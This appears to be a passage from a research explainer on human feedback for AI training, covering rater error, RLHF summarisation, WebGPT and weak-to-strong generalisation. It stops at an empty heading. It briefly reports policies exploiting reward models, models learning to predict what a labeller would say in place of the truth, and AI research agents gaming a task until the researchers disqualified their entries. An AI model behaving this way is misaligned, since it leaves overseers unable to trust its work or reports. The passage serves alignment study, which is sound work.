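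It takes many comparisons to gain this advantage. Larian and colleagues tested budgets of 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in a small grid world, and demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions at every budget. Comparisons came close only at budgets of about 15 or more. A single demonstration shows that the teacher's choice at each step was at least as good as every alternative, while a comparison adds just one condition. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations.

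The choice of pairs matters too. In a second grid world with lava to avoid, randomly chosen pairs rarely differed in whether the robot touched the lava, so the learner learned less from comparisons than from emergency stops, which tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava.

### What if the rater ranks a pair wrongly?

The proof assumes that the rater ranks every pair correctly. Each answer rules out some rewards, so one mistake can rule out the true reward. If a rater is wrong 5% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 20 comparisons right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 comparisons, it is less than 1%. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids this problem by treating each answer as evidence instead of a strict condition, so random errors can average out.

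Shared errors are more damaging. Suppose every rater overestimates how bad scratches are, and prefers a clean part with no peg to a fitted peg in a part with three scratches. The learner then concludes that c is at least 0.33. Combined with the correct comparisons on clean parts, this leaves a range of 0.33 to 0.5, which is narrower than before but excludes the true value of 0.2. The range from corrections, 0 to 0.5, still includes it.

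The comparisons that add the most information may be the hardest to judge. Christiano and colleagues note that human answers are harder to interpret when the clips have different starting points. They told their contractors to ignore how the learner got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. Someone comparing two parts that arrived in different conditions would similarly have to allow for that difference.

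The proof also assumes that the teacher demonstrates perfectly, so it does not cover people who judge a task better than they do it. Suppose an operator can't fit a peg without scratching the part twice. If the learner treats his demonstration as the best possible attempt, it will learn that scratches do no harm. But he can still correctly prefer the clean one of two finished parts, and a learner trained on that preference can learn to outperform him. If he cannot see the scratches, his ratings will not teach the learner to avoid them. With ratings, the learner is limited by the person's skill at judging the task instead of their skill at doing it. The RLIF experiments fit this, since learners did worse when the teacher's judgement was worse.

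## Which of these results carry over to language models trained on human ratings?

Some learners trained on human ratings surpassed their demonstrators in games, and language models can too, if human preference is the measure. That result is much harder to interpret for text, because an Atari game has a score that doesn't depend on the raters, and few pieces of writing have a similar measure.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

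Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). They trained language models to predict these summaries. Hired labellers then chose the better summary in each of nearly 65,000 pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and optimised the summariser against it, much as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT.

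Labellers compared models' summaries with summaries written by Reddit users. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human ratings, but only 43% of the time for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate the Reddit users' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings did better than both. Part of its lead came from writing longer summaries, but labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for length.

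Stiennon and colleagues coached their labellers to agree with the researchers' judgements and dismissed the worst performers. The labellers' choices both trained the reward model and decided which summaries won, so the win rates show that the model had learned what such labellers like. The Reddit users' summaries were also fairly easy to beat, because the users had not written them to meet the labellers' criteria. The researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of careful demonstrations, so nobody knows how well a model would have done by imitating better writers.

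Their models could also exploit a reward model, as the Atari learners did. When the researchers optimised models harder and harder against an early version of the reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

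Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π is the probability the current policy gives that summary, and π₀ is the probability under the imitating model from which training started. With β set to 0.05, a summary that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.05 × log 100 = 0.23 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.23 points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, so the summary has to be at least that much better to be worth the change. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of summary that people have rated, which also limits how far the policy can move from its demonstrators.

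### Answers preferred to the demonstrators' own

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared a model with the people who had taught it. Contractors used a text-only web browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and gave references. GPT-3 learned to copy their browsing and writing. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. In the best version, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one.

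Raters preferred the picked answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This was a fairer test than the one with the Reddit summaries, because the demonstrators worked to nearly the same criteria as the raters. But the demonstrations and the comparisons came from one pool of 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half the data. The researchers also hired newcomers, gave them only brief instructions, and had them compare the model's answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit. The newcomers preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. These raters were more independent, but they were not comparing the model with the people whose demonstrations had trained it.

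The ratings seem to account for the picked answers' lead over the demonstrators. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that imitation alone might win more than 50% of comparisons, because a copy can be less erratic than the people it copies, but their other results make this explanation unlikely. The picked answers beat ordinary answers from the imitating model 68% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across both comparisons, the imitating model would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. The ratings also left room for improvement, since the best of 64 answers, as picked by a perfect judge, would beat a fresh answer from the same model 98% of the time.

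The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch people who believe common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. These questions differed from the ones in training, so the result does not contradict the 56%, but it does show that a model whose answers raters prefer to people's can still do worse than people on a test of truth.

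### How text differs from a game or a robot task

Essays rarely have an independent score, so researchers usually check one group's preferences against another's. If both groups like confident prose, a model can raise its win rate by sounding confident, even if its essays don't get better.

Failures are also harder to see than a jammed peg, because a false sentence can look just like a true one. Summaries are relatively easy to check, since the labeller can read the original post. Checking an answer about history or medicine might take hours, so Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge only whether reliable references or common knowledge *supported* each claim. They warn that this encourages a model to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence. Raters also had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. Later experiments have tested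 whether models learn to mislead raters.

Ratings contain much less information than demonstrations. A demonstrated summary shows the learner which word to choose at every point, while a choice between two summaries gives at most one bit about the two as wholes. All the comparisons in the Reddit study add up to at most 8 kilobytes, about as much as 1,300 words of plain text. The moment when an operator takes over from a robot hints at what went wrong, but a rater's choice doesn't show which phrase made the difference, so the reward model may reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good summaries. In the Reddit study, it rewarded length too much. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

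The ratings contained too little information to teach a model to read and write. Most of that ability came from *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Nakano and colleagues call pretraining crucial to their results. Stiennon and colleagues trained models on ratings of Reddit summaries, and those models could also summarise news articles well without further training, which suggests the ratings had brought out a general ability. Most of the game and robot learners started with much less knowledge.

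A language model may know things from pretraining that its raters do not. Raters who can recognise a good answer might bring out that knowledge without having it themselves, and weak-to-strong experiments measure how well this works when labels are imperfect. But a model that outperforms its raters may have learned very little from them, and ratings alone are unlikely to bring out knowledge that the model never acquired.

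Finally, the experiments with robots and games mostly added errors at random, but people who rate text share tastes and habits, so they may make the same mistakes as each other. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose labellers liked summaries copied from the source text. The labellers rated the resulting model highly, but the researchers thought its summaries were fairly poor. In their own study, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' mistakes had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. Shared mistakes could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of easy and hard pairs of summaries.

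Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could also cause shared errors by shifting many raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but do not yet have results.

| | Games and robots | Language models | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | A score, a win or a finished task | Often only people's preferences | A high win rate may reflect skill or a good match to the raters' taste |
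| Visibility of failure | Usually obvious | A false sentence can look true | Raters may reward what looks right |
| Information in the feedback | A demonstration covers every step | A comparison gives at most one bit about whole answers | The reward model may credit the wrong feature, such as length |
| Knowledge before training | Usually little | A great deal, from pretraining | Ratings may bring out knowledge that the raters lack |
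| Rater errors | Mostly random in the experiments | Often shared | More ratings may not correct them |

### Swapped answers and reversed labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of these choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the chosen answer, but four times per person the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*. Some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

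The 91% figure is not an error rate for ratings, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary rating system would have recorded the choice correctly. In about a third of the swaps, the participant's explanation still fitted the original choice, which suggests that they partly remembered it. A better measure of rating quality is Wu's finding that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

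Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. With 50% of them reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. That was inevitable, because reversing a random half of the labels removes all the information in them, so the result is not evidence of how reliable people are.

Results at lower error rates are more informative. When Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small reward model, the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved. For a larger model, the difference halved at about 33%. But reversing 30% of the labels reduced the small model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer by only 4.5 percentage points.

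Random errors weaken a preference without changing its direction. Suppose raters prefer one answer 73% of the time and a computer reverses 30% of their labels at random. The labels will then favor that answer 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3 ≈ 59% of the time. With enough data, a reward model can still learn which answer people prefer, but with limited data, the weaker signal makes mistakes more likely. T-REX tolerated many wrong labels in some games.

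The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact. Every close pair had the wrong label, as if all the raters had misjudged fine distinctions in the same way, and a reward model trained on such labels learns to get those distinctions wrong. The experiment is therefore closer to shared error than to random error, and it suggests that robustness to random errors is not enough to protect against shared ones.

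### Ratings without a settled preference

Some ratings may not express a preference that a model could learn. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often rate chatbot answers without having a settled opinion of them. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and may answer differently a few months later.

In a dataset called PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the message "Hello" and a polite reply. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 cases involved no real preference, and that in another 32% people had formed one on the spot. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model,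 perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these percentages do not show how many ratings in general lack an underlying preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions of value, such as those about harm and politics.

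In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. Random answering could have a similar effect, since random scores on a 100-point scale average about 50 and would pull down the average for very harmful requests. In either case, collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not remove the shift. The researchers leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

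### What does it mean to exceed a rater?

A model can be right when a rater is wrong only if something other than that rater's opinion determines the right answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that ratings can serve:

- *Extension.* Raters stand in for the system's designers and try to judge as the designers would.
- *Evidence.* Raters help establish some independent fact, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a community would find a joke offensive.
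- *Authority.* Raters represent the public and have a right to decide how the system should behave.

Coyne counts the Reddit summary study as extension, because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement. A model could exceed a labeller at this task by predicting the researchers' judgements more accurately. It could also write summaries that the researchers liked better than ones they wrote themselves. But it could not judge summaries better than the researchers, because their judgement was the standard. If the model disagreed with them, it would be wrong by definition, unless they later decided that they had made a mistake.

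When ratings are evidence about facts, a model can be right when every rater is wrong. If all the raters believe a certain dose of a medicine is safe and a model correctly classifies it as dangerous, medical evidence can show that the model is right. A community's standards are a different kind of fact. A model might predict them better than any individual rater can, but it could not show that the whole community was wrong about what it finds offensive.

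A model has the least room to know better than its raters when they have the authority to decide what it should do. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election has a factual winner, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the chatbot answers such questions. If a representative panel decided that it should answer, a chatbot that refused would be disobeying the panel, even if it had a clever argument for refusing. It could still write the kind of answer they asked for better than the panel's members could.

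A single rating often mixes these purposes. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT labellers had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without clear guidance on whose standards to apply. Two models could therefore have the same win rate, one because it gets more facts right than the raters would and the other because it writes in a tone they enjoy. Separate ratings for accuracy, style and other qualities would make it easier to tell in what sense a model had surpassed people.

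### Does human judgement limit what a model can learn?

In their 2025 preprint "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton write that language models typically learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, as quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn from the results of their own actions instead, which Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, calls "experiential learning". According to *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver told WIRED again in an April 2026 interview that dependence on human data limits language models.

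AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games. If human experts had instead rated its moves one at a time, they might have given low ratings to good moves they did not understand, and the program might have stopped playing them.

The usual reply is that judging is often easier than doing, as it was with the simulated robot's backflip. Stiennon and colleagues likewise expect ratings to work better than demonstrations on tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time. On this view, human judgement has limits, but a learner can go well beyond what its raters can do before it reaches them. How far depends on the task. In the WebGPT study, a comparison was only somewhat quicker than a demonstration, taking about 10 minutes rather than about 15.

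Much of the disagreement may stem from differences in what the rater can see. A Go player who misjudges a move can still tell who won the game, and a programmer who misreads some code can still run it. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest when people must rate an action before they know its results, as with a business plan that will take years to succeed or fail. It is weaker for a short summary, which the rater can compare with the original.

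An experiment could test this on tasks with an objective score, such as writing programs that must pass hidden tests. Researchers would train copies of the same pretrained model in three ways:

1. With ratings from people who see only the program's code.
2. With ratings from people who also see what the program does when it runs.
3. With the hidden test results.

They would also measure how well the raters write programs themselves and how often they pick the better of two programs. The raters would have to keep rating throughout training, since a frozen reward model could also cause a plateau.

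The experiment would support Silver and Sutton, at least for programming, if the model rated on its code alone stopped improving once raters could no longer tell which of its programs was better, while the model trained on test results kept improving. It would support the reply if the model rated on its code alone surpassed the raters' own programming and kept pace with the model trained on test results. If only the model whose raters saw the programs run kept pace with the model trained on test results, then the other raters were judging too early, and showing them the results would solve the problem. If all three models stopped at the same level, the limit would probably lie in the pretrained model or the training method, and the experiment would not settle the question.

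## How much of a strong model's ability survives training on weaker labels?

A strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels usually becomes more accurate than the weaker model, but less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. The loss varies widely by task. The strong model recovers nearly all of its ability on some question-answering tasks, but simple training on weak labels has recovered only about a tenth of the available improvement in predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

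These results come from *weak-to-strong training*, in which a small model labels the training data for a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise a model more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and tested it on OpenAI's models. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure how much worse the strong model did when trained on weak labels instead of correct ones.

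### Measuring the loss

The experiment has three steps:

1. *Make a supervisor.* A small pretrained model trains on the correct answers to half of the questions.
2. *Train the learner.* The supervisor labels the other half, mistakes included, and a strong pretrained model trains on those labels.
3. *Find the ceiling.* A second copy of the strong model trains on correct answers instead.

All three models then take the same test, and their scores give the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

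PGR = (learner − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the learner trained on its labels scores 70%, and the ceiling, which is the same model trained on correct labels, scores 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the learner is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it is worse. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, though the learner in this example would still get 20% of the questions wrong.

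The PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 79%, 79.5% and 80% also give a PGR of 0.5, but in that case, if the middle score rose by half a point through chance, the PGR would be 1.

### GPT-2 as a supervisor for GPT-4

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table shows the results of simply training on the weak labels.

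| Task | What the model has to do | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer yes-or-no questions about sentiment, common sense, ethics and so on | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest learners |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 or more when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

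The learner beat its supervisor in almost every combination of models. In chess, however, larger learners recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some large learners with very weak supervisors even solved fewer puzzles than they had before any training on puzzles, so the weak labels had reduced the ability they started with.

Supervising in stages helped in chess. The weakest model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This *bootstrapping* improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

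### Why did reward models do worst?

The poor result for reward models matters most here, because RLHF depends on them. Burns and colleagues do not claim to have explained it, but they suggest that pretraining may not give a model a clear representation of which answer people would prefer. To test this, they first trained the strong model on the text of ChatGPT conversations, good and bad, without ratings. The PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training, so unfamiliarity with such conversations probably accounts for part of the problem.

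Some of the rest may be due to how this task defines "correct" answers. It counts people's own choices as correct, so a learner that judged answers better than those people would get no credit for it. Accuracy ranged only from about 60% to a little over 70%, even for models trained directly on the human choices.

The researchers measured how often the reward models were right, but did not optimise a policy against them. Even when PGR is high, a policy optimised that way may learn to exploit the remaining errors, as the Atari learners did with frozen reward models.

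### Why the learner can beat its supervisor

The usual explanation is that a strong model has already learned most of what the task requires. If the task is to identify angry reviews, for example, the model can already recognise anger. It only needs labels that show which property to look for, and even a supervisor that is wrong 40% of the time can provide such labels.

The supervisor's errors must also be hard for the learner to reproduce. Random errors would average out, as the blunders of weak chess players did, but a small model's errors depend on the question. For example, it may label any review containing "terrible" negative, even one that praises a film's terrible villain. A large model can learn this pattern too, but it has to override a better reading of the sentence to do so.

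Burns and colleagues found some support for the idea that weak labels can draw out ability a strong model already has. Larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though a larger network should be better able to fit any pattern, including those errors. The largest models also did well on many of the language tasks when given five correct examples and no further training, so the ability must already have been easy to elicit.

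The learners still copied many of their supervisors' errors. In the experiments, learners often agreed with their supervisors on a noticeably larger share of questions than the supervisors got right, which is a sign of copying. In the example with scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, a learner that was always right would agree with the supervisor on only 60% of questions. Suppose instead that the learner agrees with the supervisor on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, and it agrees with the supervisor on 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of all questions.

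### Telling the truth or predicting the labeller

Suppose a company trains a model to answer whether programs contain security holes, using labels from an engineer who always misses one kind of hole. Two rules fit the training data: report whether there is a hole, or report whether the engineer would say there is one. A model that follows the second rule may detect a hole the engineer would miss and still answer "no". Christiano, Cotra and Xu drew this contrast between the rules in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which is about how to get a model to report what it has worked out even when its trainers cannot check.

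The second rule fits the labels better. EleutherAI, an AI research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, describes weak-to-strong training as a contest between the evidence from the labels and the learner's initial leaning towards the truth. Some invented numbers show how the contest can go.

Suppose the learner initially considers the truthful rule 1,000 times as likely as the labeller rule, and the engineer is wrong on two programs in every ten. If the learner treats those errors as random slips, the truthful rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.2. The labeller rule gives every label a probability of 1. Ten labels, eight correct and two wrong, therefore favour the labeller rule by a factor of (1 / 0.8)⁸ × (1 / 0.2)², or about 149. After ten labels, the learner still favours the truthful rule by about 7 to 1. After twenty, it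 favours the labeller rule by about 22 to 1.

More labels of the same kind make this worse. If the engineer's errors were random, no rule could predict them, and the truthful rule would still fit the labels best.

Real training runs show a similar pattern. When the supervisor was much weaker than the learner, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 in reward modelling, compared with training to the end. But finding that point would require correct answers.

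### Training the learner to trust itself

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which makes the learner's own answer part of its training target. In a simplified form,

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · learner's answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the learner gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the learner towards 0.4, and so towards answering "no". With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the learner keeps answering "yes".

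This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest supervisor trained the largest learner. It reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. When the two models were closer in size, it helped little or slightly hurt performance. It can also reinforce wrong answers that the learner is confident about.

EleutherAI found that the basic effect was robust. When a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters trained a learner with 8 billion, the PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Judging by Burns and colleagues' results, the confidence loss should have only a small effect at this scale. Several other changes, such as dropping suspicious labels or having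 the learner relabel its own data, did not consistently improve performance.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) related the learner's improvement to how far it departs from its supervisor's labels, a quantity they call *misfit*. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state a simple version. Let f be the correct answer to a question, g the supervisor's label and s the trained learner's answer, all of them numbers. Then

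E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − f)²] = E[(g − s)²],

where E is the average over all questions. The left side is how much more accurate the learner is than its supervisor, measured in squared error, and the right side is how much the two disagree.

Suppose a supervisor marks essays three points too high and, equally often, adds or takes off another four points for handwriting. Its marks are then either 7 points too high or 1 too low, and its average squared error is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25. The learner sees only typed text, so it cannot reproduce the handwriting error, but it can learn to mark everything three points too high, which gives a squared error of 9. That is 16 lower than the supervisor's error, and 16 is also the average squared difference between the two sets of marks.

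A learner that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly therefore gains nothing. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a learner that picks the closest fit from a linear family of rules, and a correct rule that belongs to that family. Under those assumptions, anyone could estimate the learner's gain without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how much it disagrees with its supervisor.

Li and Cai show that, without the last assumption, a learner can do better or worse than its supervisor at the same misfit. They construct two situations with identical labels, identical learners and a misfit of 1. In one, the learner's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. A researcher cannot distinguish the two situations with any amount of unlabelled data, but can with a modest number of correct labels.

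They also show that the most accurate supervisor need not be the best one to learn from. In one pair of examples, both supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the learner's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, depending on whether the supervisor's largest errors are of a kind the learner can reproduce. A company that chooses raters by accuracy alone could therefore pick ones who are worse to learn from.

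Linear learners leave out much of what happens in a neural network. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear network whose supervisor can detect only easy clues. Suppose the task is to recognise dogs, and a face is an easy clue while a tail is a hard one. The supervisor labels photographs correctly when they show a face. Many of those photographs also show a tail, so the learner can learn that tails go with dogs. It can then recognise a dog from behind, where the supervisor would have to guess.

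This requires enough photographs that show both. With plenty of data, the learner's error on new photographs falls close to zero early in training, when it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's labels. In the researchers' experiments, continuing to train the learner until it matched every label raised its error back to about the supervisor's level.

### Automated researchers and a PGR of 0.97

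In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic described a study in which AI agents looked for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a learner with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had the least success.

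Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how a learner's own knowledge can repair its labels. The strong model is asked several times, in different wording, which answer is better. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on questions of each kind and combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor picks B on a kind of question it gets wrong 40% of the time. The chance that A is better is

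0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%,

so the training label favours A. If the supervisor erred only 10% of the time on such questions, the figure would be 31% and the label would favour B.

The agents had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from the correct answers. Nobody could run such a server for tasks that people cannot judge, so the 0.97 should not be taken as the share of ability that a weak supervisor can bring out unaided. Some agents also tried to get around the task. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

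Tests on other data are more informative. The researchers applied the best method to judging solutions in mathematics and programming, changing only its settings. The PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the learner worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code.

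The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, it was the one that combines labels by Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore does not show whether the 0.97 method would work at that scale. The strong model's preferences between answers were too slight to correct the labels. If it gives each answer a 50% chance, Bayes' rule leaves the supervisor's judgment unchanged. Wen and colleagues suspect that their prompt was too crude, because it let the model reply only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

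### When the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of material it was trained on. People supervising a more capable model may not have that advantage, because the model may produce work unlike anything they have judged before.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs degraded in 19 ways, such as by blur or noise. In 11 of the 19 cases, the learner was less accurate than its supervisor. The improvement Burns and colleagues found almost everywhere is therefore not guaranteed.

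One proposed remedy is to use several supervisors and have the learner set how much weight to give each. The learner starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights as it trains. In most cases it ended up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without being told which one that was. Like the vote among chess players, this works only if the supervisors make different mistakes.

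### Asking less of the supervisor

A learner can also skip the labels it does not need. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. When the predicted chance was above 80%, the model trained on its own answer. Otherwise it used the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy when GPT-2 supervised a model with 14 billion parameters.

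| Accuracy (%) | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Learner, all weak labels | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Learner, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Learner, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best on all three datasets, but it recovered only 15% of the gap on the reading questions. The confidence loss left the learner worse than GPT-2 on those questions, with a PGR of −0.11. Part of the selective method's advantage comes from correct answers, because the model used other datasets with known answers to learn when it was likely to be right.

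Another approach is to have the supervisor criticise answers instead of labelling them. A reader who can't solve a physics problem may still notice that the solution never used one of the given facts. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model comment on the answer, and the strong model revise it. They then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading the comments, but without seeing them.

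On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 difficult science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept only comments that led to a correct revised answer, so it also used correct answers during training.

Some of the benefit may come from the chance to revise. In a separate test without training, the strong model made 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 77.8% of tasks. When each attempt was revised after a fresh comment, the figure rose to 90.8%. It was still 88.0% when the researchers chose a bad comment for each task, preferring one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused it for all 16 attempts. But on the science questions, bad comments removed the whole benefit, so the content of the comments mattered there.

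### Correct labels on easier tasks

People will still be able to judge some of a more capable model's work correctly. An engineer who cannot review a million lines of code can still review fifty. That suggests training the model only on tasks people can judge correctly and relying on it to apply what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Burns and colleagues tried a version of it, and Hase and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*.

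Correct labels on easy tasks have an advantage over poor labels on hard ones because they don't favour the labeller rule over the truthful one. In the engineer example, each batch of ten labels multiplied the odds of the labeller rule relative to the truthful one by about 149. If every label is correct, both rules predict all of them, so the learner keeps its initial leaning towards the truth however many labels it sees.

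But the easy tasks don't rule out the labeller rule either. A model that predicts what the engineer would say will answer every question about short programs correctly, and will go wrong only on the long ones that nobody can check. *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, a 2025 study cited by Jin and colleagues, documents a similar failure, in which strong models behave as intended where the supervisor is knowledgeable but not where it is ignorant. Easy tasks may also teach the model rules that fail on harder ones. If nearly all the correct short programs are tidy, the model may learn to approve programs for being tidy.

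Poor labels on hard tasks at least show the learner what hard tasks look like. Whether to train on them or on easy tasks instead depends on whether the learner picks up the supervisor's errors on hard tasks more easily than it generalizes from easy tasks to hard ones. Lang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence of this generalization, since their model's sense of which questions it could answer carried over from easier questions to harder ones, and from science to reading, common sense and mathematics. But recognizing which questions it can answer is a narrower skill than answering them correctly.

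It may be best to train on both weak and correct labels. Li and Cai proved that, for linear learners, combining weak supervisors with a few correct labels can beat any method that uses the correct labels alone. This happens when correct labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and the supervisors together capture most of the right answer. However, Li and Cai's correct labels came from the same mix of questions as the test, not only from the easy ones.

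### Is a small model a fair stand-in for a person?

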